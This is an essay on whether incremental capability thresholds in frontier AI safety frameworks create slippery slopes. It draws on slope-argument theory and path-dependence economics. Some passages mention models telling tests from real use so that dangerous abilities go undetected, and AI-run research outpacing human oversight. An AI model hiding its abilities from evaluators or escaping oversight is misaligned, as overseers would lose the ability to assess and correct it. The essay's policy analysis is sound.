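# When incremental AI capability thresholds create slippery slopes

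## Capability thresholds and the worry that small steps add up

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer says it will need stronger safeguards. Several of the largest AI companies use such thresholds to decide whether to keep training each model and whether to release it. Because these decisions come in a series, some critics worry about a slippery slope, in which a step that looks acceptable on its own makes a later, much worse step more likely. Many of the people who build these systems think roughly the opposite, that short steps are safer because people can learn from each one before taking the next.

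The thresholds apply to frontier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines these as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. The models that qualify therefore change over time, and newer ones have since overtaken the paper's examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

A developer trains such a model by using computers to adjust a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the danger could come from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release the resulting model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk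 depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, work will pause unless specific safeguards are in place. The standard example is help with biological weapons. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the condition is that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

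The "then" consists of several safeguards. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's conversations, block dangerous material. Access controls lift some of those blocks for trusted users, who may have good reason to ask about pathogens. Testers inside and outside the company keep trying to get around the classifiers, and security measures protect the model's weights from theft. The safeguards depend on one another because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

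OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold, called High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then secure the model's weights and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering work without human intervention. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

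In practice, the condition in an if-then commitment is harder to apply than the response, because tests seldom give a clear yes or no. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, without proof of danger, because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The same report warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. The company that made the commitment also usually decides whether its condition has been met. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

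### The frameworks of three developers

Developers make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary policies but have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

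Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, which matched stronger protections to greater capabilities, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the next set of protections in place in time. Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also provides for regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026).

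Some of Anthropic's restraint is now not tied to those thresholds. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also plans to publish a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

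OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In a May 2026 companion document that applies the framework to Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. By August, the company had decided that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and announced a rewrite, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The old thresholds remained in use, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should be required to produce structured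 safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to defenses against misuse after release.

Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover misuse in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, as well as the automation of AI research. The company tests for early warning signs so it can prepare a response before a model reaches one of these levels. A revision in September 2025 added a level for harmful manipulation.

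### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also used a cruder measure, the amount of computation it takes to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and places stricter duties on its provider, if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic calculations.

A developer can count the operations used to train a model and forecast the total before training starts. But the count is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, and may be getting worse. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including giving a model more computing power while it works out an answer. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Capability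 thresholds would then trigger the safeguards.

Both measures are proxies for risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries limit risk directly. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with clear limits of that kind, and they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend that companies use such limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

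Capability thresholds may be easier to loosen gradually than compute thresholds. There is little room to dispute whether a training run passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and changing the European threshold requires a public legal act. But whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help is a judgment, which company staff often make shortly before a planned release, under a policy the company can revise.

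### The case for small steps

OpenAI releases a succession of more powerful systems and tries to learn from each, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives an early version of the argument for this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) OpenAI argues there that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They can also work out what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

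OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases its case for gradual deployment on how it expects AI to progress. If AI jumped from toy problems to changing the world in one step, developers could learn little about the world-changing system from earlier ones, and they could practice only by treating weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI says it took that approach to GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

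In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restated the view that society needs time to contend with, understand and absorb each new level of AI capability. OpenAI's *Ten years* says the strategy was controversial when the company adopted it and has since become the industry standard.

The argument works only if somebody acts on the lesson before the next step, and OpenAI's statements allow for stopping. The company calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. It foresees models whose risks would be unacceptable even given their benefits, and might confine those models to controlled settings or trusted users. Altman says iterative deployment is not the only safety strategy and expects periods when developers will have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further.

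### The case against them

Skeptics of this reasoning can accept that developers learn from releases but question what they learn. A release that does no visible harm may show that the model was safe, or only that nobody happened to misuse it in a way that came to light, and the company may be unable to tell which. Meanwhile, users come to rely on the model and rivals match it. The next model then looks like a modest addition to what people already use, so it is easier to accept than it would have been at the start, and nobody is ever asked to approve the total increase in capability.

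The dispute over GPT-2 is a small example. After OpenAI described its early caution as the result of a mistaken view of progress, Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected. In remarks that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that GPT-2's staged release was already iterative and that many safety experts appreciated the caution, given what was known at the time. In posts from March 2025, he also complained that the burden of proof was shifting. To him, OpenAI seemed to be treating concerns as alarmist, and leaving itself free to keep shipping, unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A year later, Altman called the GPT-2 worry misplaced in retrospect but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

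If progress is smooth, one model's harmless record is considerable evidence about the next. But smooth progress may also make it harder to hold a model back, because no single model stands out as the one to withhold.

### Step A and outcome B

Step A is a first decision that is acceptable on its own, and outcome B is the later decision or state that critics fear. Testing the worry means asking whether taking step A makes B more likely than it would otherwise be. For example, a developer might release a new model when its tests cannot quite rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, with most of the promised safeguards working and the rest due within a month. Sensible people might approve that release as a step A, even if they disagree about whether it makes B more likely.

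Pressure from competitors could push a company toward B whether or not it had taken A. Anthropic, for example, explains its rewritten policy by a collective action problem: if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

B could be at least three different things. The most obvious is that the company releases a model without the promised safeguards. In this case the company breaks its written promise without changing it, so an outsider with enough access could find the breach by comparing the promise with what the company did.

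A company may instead weaken the promise itself, so that its conduct can always comply with its current policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risk below acceptable levels. In the 2026 version, Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Not every revision is a retreat. Anthropic has always intended its policy to change over time, and OpenAI builds revision into its framework so that outdated methods do not become fixed rules. It can be difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company dropped a test because it was useless or because it was inconvenient.

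The remaining candidate is a situation in which AI takes over AI research without adequate oversight. Both companies have a threshold for this capability. OpenAI sets its Critical line at fully automated AI research, and one sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or for a doubling in the rate of progress that automation plausibly did much to cause. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by about 81.

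OpenAI fears that new risks would then emerge faster than its oversight could identify them. Anthropic adds that AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessments by then, so people would have to treat that evidence as suspect. There may also be no clear date when this happens, because a company can hand debugging to AI, then running experiments, then choosing which experiments to run, without anyone deciding to hand over research as a whole.

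## What a slippery slope argument claims and when it is sound

A person who makes a slippery slope argument opposes step A because of what it may lead to, while granting, at least for the sake of discussion, that A itself is tolerable. In 1910 the logician Alfred Sidgwick called this the "thin edge of the wedge" objection, which holds that once we begin on a certain course, we will find no consistent place to stop. Later logic textbooks usually listed it as a fallacy, though some admitted that individual slope arguments could be good. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) sets out what a reasonable one would have to contain.

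Many warnings about bad consequences are not slippery slope arguments. Walton borrows an example about legalizing cannabis from the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford. Someone who opposes legalization because more people would get lung disease is pointing to an ordinary side effect. The argument that attitudes to harder drugs might soften, so that heroin becomes legal too, is a slippery slope argument because it depends on a later decision that people would now reject.

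### Four forms of the argument

Walton distinguishes four forms of the argument by what moves people from A to B. In the sorites form, named after the Greek word for a heap, it is vagueness. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then after enough repetitions a single grain must be a heap. This puzzle can become a slippery slope when people decide a series of cases by comparing each with the last, though on its own it is not a warning against any action.

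Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, give a numerical version. They place every possible case on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 is the clearest case against it. Decision-makers treat two cases alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. They act in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.90 because it is similar, then in one at 0.85. After 17 steps they act in a case at 0.10, which is close to the clearest case for not acting. Each comparison was accurate, but x can resemble y, and y can resemble z, while x and z have little in common. If the decision-makers had started with a clear case for doing nothing, the same habit would have led them to do nothing in cases higher and higher on the scale.

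In the precedent form, making an exception to a rule obliges people to treat similar cases the same way. Walton's example is *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court sided with a man who had burned an American flag at a protest. Justice William Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid this could also forbid burning state flags, copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He argued that judges would have to consult their own political preferences to decide which symbols were special enough, and then impose those preferences on everyone else. Walton identifies four things that drive such a series of cases: court rulings bind later courts, judges want to be consistent with what they have accepted, terms such as "free speech" are open to reinterpretation, and the law is meant to treat like cases alike.

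In the causal form, A changes the world in a way that brings B about, so A and B need not resemble each other. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a country that adopts publicly funded health care. People no longer pay the full cost of their risky habits, so they take more risks and public health spending rises. Taxpayers who would once have opposed rules about diet or sex may then support them to save money, even though their values haven't changed.

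Walton calls the combination of these forms the full slippery slope argument, and a changing climate of opinion drives it. An opponent of voluntary euthanasia might argue that legal approval will make the public more comfortable with ending lives, that courts will extend the permission to similar patients, and that because "voluntary" is vague, it will be hard to see how far the practice has moved.

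Logical and causal slippery slopes can be hard to tell apart in practice. Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, describes an employer who wants to improve one worker's conditions but worries about the others. The slope looks logical if fairness would oblige him to do the same for everyone, and causal if the other workers would merely come to expect it. But they would probably expect it because they thought fairness required it.

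### Walton's basic scheme

Walton reduces these forms to one scheme, in which an agent considers an action and a critic advises against it. It has six premises:

- Initial premise: the agent is considering an action, A<sub>0</sub>.
- Sequential premise: A<sub>0</sub> would lead to A<sub>1</sub>, which would lead to A<sub>2</sub>, and so on as far as A<sub>n</sub>.
- Indeterminacy premise: part of the sequence is a gray zone, and nobody can say exactly where it begins or ends.
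- Control premise: the agent can stop until she reaches some unknown point in the gray zone.
- Loss of control premise: after that point she can no longer stop, and continues to A<sub>n</sub>.
- Catastrophic outcome premise: A<sub>n</sub> is a catastrophe, which she should avoid if possible.

The conclusion is that the agent should not take the first step. Walton also describes drivers, which are forces that make it harder and harder to stop. A critic may add drivers as premises to support the others.

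To show that such an argument can be reasonable, Walton invents a student, Alice, who is offered heroin at a party, and her father, Bob, who advises her never to try it. The pleasure of the first doses is a driver, and Alice may see no harm from them. People differ in how quickly they become addicted, so she cannot know in advance which dose will be the last one she is able to refuse. Once her body depends on the drug, withdrawal symptoms become a second driver. Alice might be right at first that she can stop whenever she wants, and keep saying so after it is no longer true.

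Bob's argument is strong because he can support each premise with facts about addiction. Public arguments often omit most of the premises. When British legislators voted in 2015 to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, critics called it the first step on the road to "designer babies". *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton thinks this reply defeats the argument as the critics stated it, since they gave only a first step and a bad outcome. The original case for the procedure then holds again, unless the critics can supply the missing premises.

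Walton also uses critical questions, which are standard ways to check an argument for gaps. One of the most important is whether someone can draw a bright line in the gray zone that would stop the slide. A defender of A need not know yet exactly where the line will go, because courts often arrive at workable lines by testing a rule on new cases. Other questions follow from the premises. What are the steps between A and B? What evidence is there that each leads to the next? Why would the agent become unable to stop? Another question is whether the argument is really a slope argument or just an ordinary warning about consequences. Good answers to these questions do not prove that B will happen, but Walton (1992) holds that a properly used slope argument can shift the burden of proof to the other side.

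Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, argues that Walton's scheme fails to distinguish slope arguments from other arguments about consequences. The loss of control premise also fits addiction better than politics or business. A legislature or company can nearly always stop in principle, but the worry is that it becomes less and less likely to.

### Schauer's danger case and Williams's two results

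The legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 1985 account of slippery slope arguments centers on likelihood. As Mayo explains, Schauer contrasts an "instant case", the decision people face now, with a "danger case", a later one they would find intolerable. Someone making a slope argument concedes that the instant case is unobjectionable in itself but predicts that accepting it will make the danger case more likely. People must also be able to distinguish the two cases in words.

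Schauer separates the slippery slope argument from three other kinds of objection. The simplest is an objection to the case at hand. For example, we can explain why a government should not censor *Hamlet* without appealing to a slippery slope.

An argument from excess breadth objects that the reason given for a rule already covers too much. Suppose a government bans the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb because they could endanger the public. The same reason would justify banning much material that the First Amendment obviously protects. The rule is already faulty, even if no one ever extends it.

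An argument from added authority is about who gets to decide. When a court approves six-person juries, it also rules that it has the power to set the size of juries, and someone might object to that power without objecting to six-person juries.

Mayo accepts most of this but doubts that the last two boundaries hold. People who object to a court's power over jury size probably fear what it will do next, such as approving even smaller juries. Courts also give reasons that show how far a ruling reaches, but other people often act without being clear about theirs. A grandparent who buys one grandchild an unusually expensive present may or may not have set a rule for the rest. An AI company that releases a model early without explaining why leaves the same uncertainty about its next model.

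Mayo also requires intermediate cases between the instant case and the danger case. A woman who returns to a violent husband risks another assault, but Mayo calls this a cliff rather than a slope. On a slope, early decisions gradually corrupt some principle or capacity for judgment, so people later accept what they would now refuse.

For Mayo, a slope argument is legitimate if the instant case significantly raises the risk of the danger case, and the danger case is bad enough that the attractions of the instant case are not worth that risk. People often reason this way, for example when they decline the first potato chip. Whether the risk increases is an empirical question, and the logical possibility of the danger case does not settle it. In a discussion of Schauer, the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist gives the example of the US government's power to tax income. In theory the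 government could set the rate at 100 percent and wreck the economy, but it has no incentive to do so, so there is no slope. Schauer himself thought people exaggerated many slope claims and that such claims "deserve to be viewed skeptically".

In *Which slopes are slippery?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) separates arguments about a horrible result from arguments about an arbitrary one. In his example of a horrible result, the law limits how long scientists may experiment on embryos left over from in vitro fertilization, but opponents foresee longer and longer periods until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. With an arbitrary result, the objection is to the slope itself, because any place to stop seems no better than the places on either side.

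The European compute threshold is arbitrary in this sense, because a model trained with slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations need not be more dangerous than one trained with slightly fewer. But that alone is no reason to think lawmakers will keep moving the threshold. To show that they will, a critic would have to explain what Williams calls the "natural progression" from one position to the next. He considers the meaning of that phrase the central question about slope arguments.

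### How accepting one argument leads to accepting another

Rizzo and Whitman focus on how accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept another that supports the worse decision. In law, ethics and public policy, people usually have to justify what they do, so a slope connects arguments as well as actions. Rizzo and Whitman set aside slopes in which one event causes another without anyone having to be persuaded.

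They describe four levels at which people argue: decisions, the rules that guide them, the theories that justify those rules, and the research program, meaning the broad assumptions a community shares, which limits the theories people take seriously. Suppose a student who misses an exam asks to take it later, and his professor refuses because the rule requires a doctor's note. The student replies that his great-aunt has died and that the rule was meant to allow for good excuses. He is now arguing about what the rule should be. If the professor gives in, it may be unclear whether she has made one exception or changed the rule, and the next student has good reason to assume she changed it.

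To predict a slide, a critic needs to know what decision-makers will regard as similar. Rizzo and Whitman expect slopes to be more likely when decision-makers hold conflicting theories, when the theory they share is vague, or when their field places few limits on new theories. They also describe "empirical vagueness", where a standard is clearly worded but nobody has the information needed to apply it. Capability thresholds can be vague in both ways, since "meaningful" help to a novice is an imprecise phrase and the tests for it are often inconclusive.

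Rizzo and Whitman also distinguish slope arguments from the slope events they warn about. A person who warns of a slide may persuade others to refuse the first step and so prevent it. The absence of disaster therefore does not prove the warning right or wrong, though people who issue warnings can be tempted to take credit whenever no disaster occurs.

### Volokh's definition and mechanisms

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, gives the broadest definition in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He includes every situation in which a decision A that you might like makes it materially more likely that others will make a decision B that you oppose. The change can come in many small steps or one large one, and through logic, psychology or politics. The definition does not require a gray zone or a loss of control. Volokh defines slopes this broadly because someone deciding whether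 to support A should care how likely it is to bring about B, and has little reason to care how it does so.

Volokh illustrates his mechanisms with the claim that gun registration leads to confiscation. With registration, the government would know where the guns are, which would make confiscation easier. He calls this a cost-lowering slope. Registration might also give police legal grounds to search the homes of registered owners. In an attitude-altering slope, people would come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the state grants. Under small change tolerance, they would ignore registration as too minor to fight. If registration discouraged people from buying guns, owners would lose voting strength, which Volokh calls a political power slope. A successful registration law could also create political momentum for supporters of gun control. He adds equality slopes, where a rule of equal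 treatment forces an extension of A, administration cost slopes, and enforcement-need slopes, where people demand strict enforcement of a law because they dislike seeing it ignored. For guns, he considers only the first two routes, which make confiscation practically or legally easier, fairly plausible.

Volokh thinks slippery slopes would be unlikely if people were fully rational, had unlimited time for political decisions and had single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favorite. Suppose the options, in order, are no change, A and B. Someone whose first choice is no change then prefers A to B. If 30 percent of voters want no change, 40 percent want A and 30 percent want B, the supporters of A and B can pass A with 70 percent of the vote. If someone then proposes B, the supporters of A can join the opponents of any change and defeat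 it, again with 70 percent. As long as nobody's views shift, those who want only A can vote for it without risking B.

That safety can disappear if some voters prefer both extremes to the middle. Rizzo and Whitman give a hypothetical example in which a country considers a more generous welfare system and then considers adding limits on immigration.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
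|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Generous welfare | No change | Generous welfare with immigration limits |
| 49% | No change | Generous welfare with immigration limits | Generous welfare |
| 2% | Generous welfare with immigration limits | Generous welfare | No change |

Generous welfare beats no change by 51 percent to 49. Once it is in place, a different 51 percent votes to add the immigration limits. Yet 98 percent of voters prefer the original system to having both policies. They could vote to go back, but reversing a policy is often expensive, so both policies may stay in place. None of these voters changed their minds. The group that wanted generous welfare alone failed to anticipate how the others would vote next.

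Slopes also become more likely when people lack the time or ability to think every decision through. A busy voter can sensibly learn little about a minor proposal, or rely on rules of thumb, such as taking what the law already allows as a guide to what is right. People also judge an option partly by what they compare it with, so adopting A can make B look less extreme. Volokh considers all of these conditions common among voters, legislators and judges. None of them seems unique to politics, since executives approving an AI release also have limited time and use rules of thumb.

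### Objections to slope arguments

One objection to slippery slope arguments is that people who can distinguish A from B now will be able to do so later. The legal scholar Rick Hills, whose criticism appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, says that reasoning has plenty of "conceptual ledges", or natural stopping points, for anyone who looks for them. Rizzo and Whitman describe a related complaint, which they call the automaton objection, that people who make slippery slope arguments seem to treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot help doing the wrong thing.

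Volokh replies that the objection confuses the people who draw a line today with the people who will decide about B, who may be different. Others may not choose a line even if it is a good one, and A may need to sway only a minority if that minority holds the deciding votes. Rizzo and Whitman add that A can change the incentives around B, so even people who see the distinction clearly have more reason to ignore it. The objection is much stronger when the same people will make both decisions under the same incentives and have written down in advance what separates A from B.

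Others object that each proposal should be judged on its merits. If A leads to B, they may argue, a rational person would already have counted the harm of B against A. Rizzo and Whitman point out that this concedes the argument. People often overlook distant effects, and a slope argument draws attention to them. Decision-makers may also enjoy the benefits of A while others bear the harm. A judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic person enjoys being kind, while everyone who relies on the rule loses a little security.

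A variant of this objection is that future people should be free to judge B by their own values and knowledge. Rizzo and Whitman answer that A can help create the circumstances in which B looks attractive, and that people today may reasonably care which circumstances they create. Their answer is incomplete when the later decision rests on better evidence. For example, a company may drop a safeguard after discovering that it does nothing, in which case the company was wrong to insist on it earlier.

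In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette accepts that some slope arguments are cogent but thinks it prudent to avoid them in moral and political debate, since people use them mainly to defend the status quo by making others fear change. That is a good reason to be suspicious of slope arguments, but it does not settle whether a particular prediction is correct. Also, people who expect B may reject a useful A if nobody takes their fear seriously. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency and suggests that a credible guarantee against B can make it easier to agree on A.

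Another objection is that if the possibility of a slide were enough to rule out a first step, people could do almost nothing. Volokh himself gives the example of a police force. Creating one may lead to arming it, some officers may become willing to shoot innocent people, and the country may eventually become a police state. This has happened in some places, yet hardly anyone concludes that countries should do without police. The same reasoning might also rule out refusing to act, since that too can set off a series of bad decisions.

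David Enoch turns this complaint into a slope argument in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001). He says slope arguments rely on people being imperfect at making distinctions and sticking to them. But then people will also be bad at distinguishing good slope arguments from bad ones. If they start using the good ones, they will end up using the bad ones too, so they should use none. Anyone convinced by this has accepted a slope argument, so it is an awkward case for a total ban. It works better as a reason to demand a specific mechanism each time, with evidence that the mechanism is strong enough to outweigh the benefits of A.

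### Testing a claim about AI releases

Suppose a critic says of the AI company's release described earlier, with the last of the promised safeguards a month away, "If this model is released with partial safeguards, later ones will be released with none." As in the designer babies example, the critic has named a first step and a bad outcome but left out most of what should connect them.

The critic's argument includes Walton's initial premise, since the company is considering the release, but it lacks the sequential premise. The critic might supply it by predicting that the company will release the next model with a promised safeguard but no date for it, and a later model under a revised policy that no longer mentions that safeguard.

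The critic has not named any drivers either. Staff might cite the first release as a precedent, or customers might come to expect new models sooner. Pressure from competitors, an obvious candidate, would exist without the early release too, so it does little to show that the release is to blame.

The indeterminacy and control premises are unstated but easy to supply. "Partial safeguards" is indeterminate because it could mean that one access control is unfinished or that only one classifier works, and the tests may not show how much protection the model needs. The company has control because it can finish the safeguards and hold the next model until they are ready.

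The loss of control premise is much harder to defend. A company that has released five models early can still delay the sixth. It can also restrict a model it has already released, if the model runs on its own computers. If it has published the weights, it cannot take them back, but it can still withhold the next set. The critic could argue that the company will come to depend on the revenue from early releases, or that employees who would have objected will leave. Either would make stopping harder, but the company could still stop, whereas Bob fears that Alice could not.

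The catastrophic outcome premise is incomplete. Releasing a model without safeguards does little damage if the model cannot do much harm, so the critic must add that later models will be dangerous, for example because they could help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers cannot easily dismiss this premise, because they adopted capability thresholds out of concern for that possibility.

The company could answer with a bright line, such as publishing the date by which the remaining safeguards will be ready and promising to withdraw the model if it misses that date. This answer is more convincing if outsiders can check whether the safeguards work and the company cannot change the terms alone. Otherwise, as Rizzo and Whitman warn, the slippery slope may apply to the rule instead of the decision. The company could follow its policy in each decision but revise the policy between decisions.

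Under Volokh's definition, the critic could claim only that releasing this model early makes it materially more likely that the company will later release a dangerous one with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have required. She would no longer have to show that the company will lose control or end up with no safeguards at all. She would still have to name a mechanism and compare what the company is likely to do after an early release with what it would do if it waited the extra month.

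## Path dependence, and how to tell it from a trend

The critic's comparison is hard to make because B can follow A even when A didn't cause it. If a company releases one model early and the next with weaker safeguards, the first release may have led to the second, or the company may have been reacting to the same rival both times. Economists and political scientists face a similar problem when they ask whether history could have gone differently. They call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on which earlier steps people took, whereas a trend ends up in much the same place whichever steps came first.

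The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. The more drivers choose one side, the better that side becomes for everyone else, so eventually they all drive on the same side. But a small early event, such as a dog running into the road, may decide which side. Arthur calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events would, in all likelihood, lead to the same result.

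In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) defines path-dependent processes as non-ergodic ones, in which events along the way change the long-run probabilities of the possible outcomes. Early events can change these probabilities without determining the outcome.

### Urns and coins

The standard illustration of path dependence is the Pólya urn. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. After a second red it is three in four. Over many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

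If the first draw is red, red has a 75 percent chance of holding the majority in the long run. If it is blue, that chance is 25 percent. Later draws matter less. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each color, the chance of a lasting red majority is 54 percent if the next draw is red and 46 percent if it is blue.

Unlike draws from the urn, coin tosses don't depend on earlier results. After ten heads in a row, a fair coin still has an even chance of landing heads. A better model of a trend is a biased coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Heads will usually follow heads, so an onlooker might think that each one makes the next more likely, and the run can look exactly like a run of reds from the urn. But if someone had turned the first toss over to tails, the later tosses would have come out the same.

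The political scientist Scott Page points out in *Path Dependence* (2006) that only the number of red and blue draws matters in the Pólya urn, not their order. Drawing three reds and then a blue leaves the same urn as drawing a blue and then three reds. He therefore reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order can matter too. David's broader definition includes the urn, and it is enough for a slippery slope because the critic only needs to show that A changes the odds of B. Order can matter for AI as well. A company that finishes its safeguards before releasing a model ends up with the same model and safeguards as one that releases first and finishes them later, but the second company spends some time unprotected and may lose its reason to finish the safeguards.

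Page also shows that a process can reinforce itself without being path dependent in the long run. In one of his urns, drawing either color makes that color more likely on the next draw, but one color gains so many more balls that it always ends up filling nearly the whole urn. So even if each AI release encourages the next, the industry might have reached the same point without the first one.

### Lock-in and its critics

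Arthur uses a simple model to explain how a market can become stuck. Suppose steam and gasoline engines compete for buyers, and both improve as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer steam and half prefer gasoline. A gasoline enthusiast might value a gasoline engine at 10 more than a steam engine when nobody owns either, while each earlier buyer adds 2 to the value of the engine he bought. Once steam leads by more than five buyers, even the gasoline enthusiasts choose steam, so gasoline engines stop selling, and a small subsidy will not revive them. Before that point, either engine could have won, depending on the order in which buyers happened to arrive.

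This raised the possibility that markets get stuck with inferior products. David's best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had survived because of its early lead, even though the Dvorak layout was better. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that much alleged lock-in is either efficient or unavoidable. Their example is the victory of VHS over Beta, a rival format for home video recorders. If the two formats were equally good, VHS may have won by chance, but nobody was worse off. If Beta later proved better in ways that nobody could have foreseen, buyers may regret the result, but they made no mistake. The market made an avoidable error only if people knew that Beta was better and had a feasible way to choose it together. Liebowitz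 and Margolis think such errors are very hard to establish, partly because people who are losing out have a reason to find a better arrangement.

The same objection applies to slippery slopes. Showing that an early AI release shaped later ones does not show that the later ones were harmful, or that anyone could have known better. David replies that path dependence never implied inefficiency. A bad outcome that nobody foresaw may still have depended on the first step, and people who can foresee it next time have reason to refuse that step. Those who lose are also less likely to find a better arrangement when the AI is dangerous, since many of the people at risk from a misused model are not the company's customers and have no part in its decision.

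### The counterfactual test

Volokh divides the decision about A into three questions: how much you like A, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. The last of these calls for a comparison, which is the counterfactual test:

Effect of A on B = P(B if A) − P(B if not A)

The expected harm from the slope is the amount by which A raises the probability of B, multiplied by the harm B would do. Suppose A has a benefit of 10, B would do 100 in harm, and B has a 30 percent chance of happening without A. If A raises that chance to 35 percent, the expected harm is 5 percent of 100, or 5, and A is still worth taking. If A raises it to 45 percent, the expected harm is 15, which is more than A's benefit. The break-even point is an increase of 10 percentage points.

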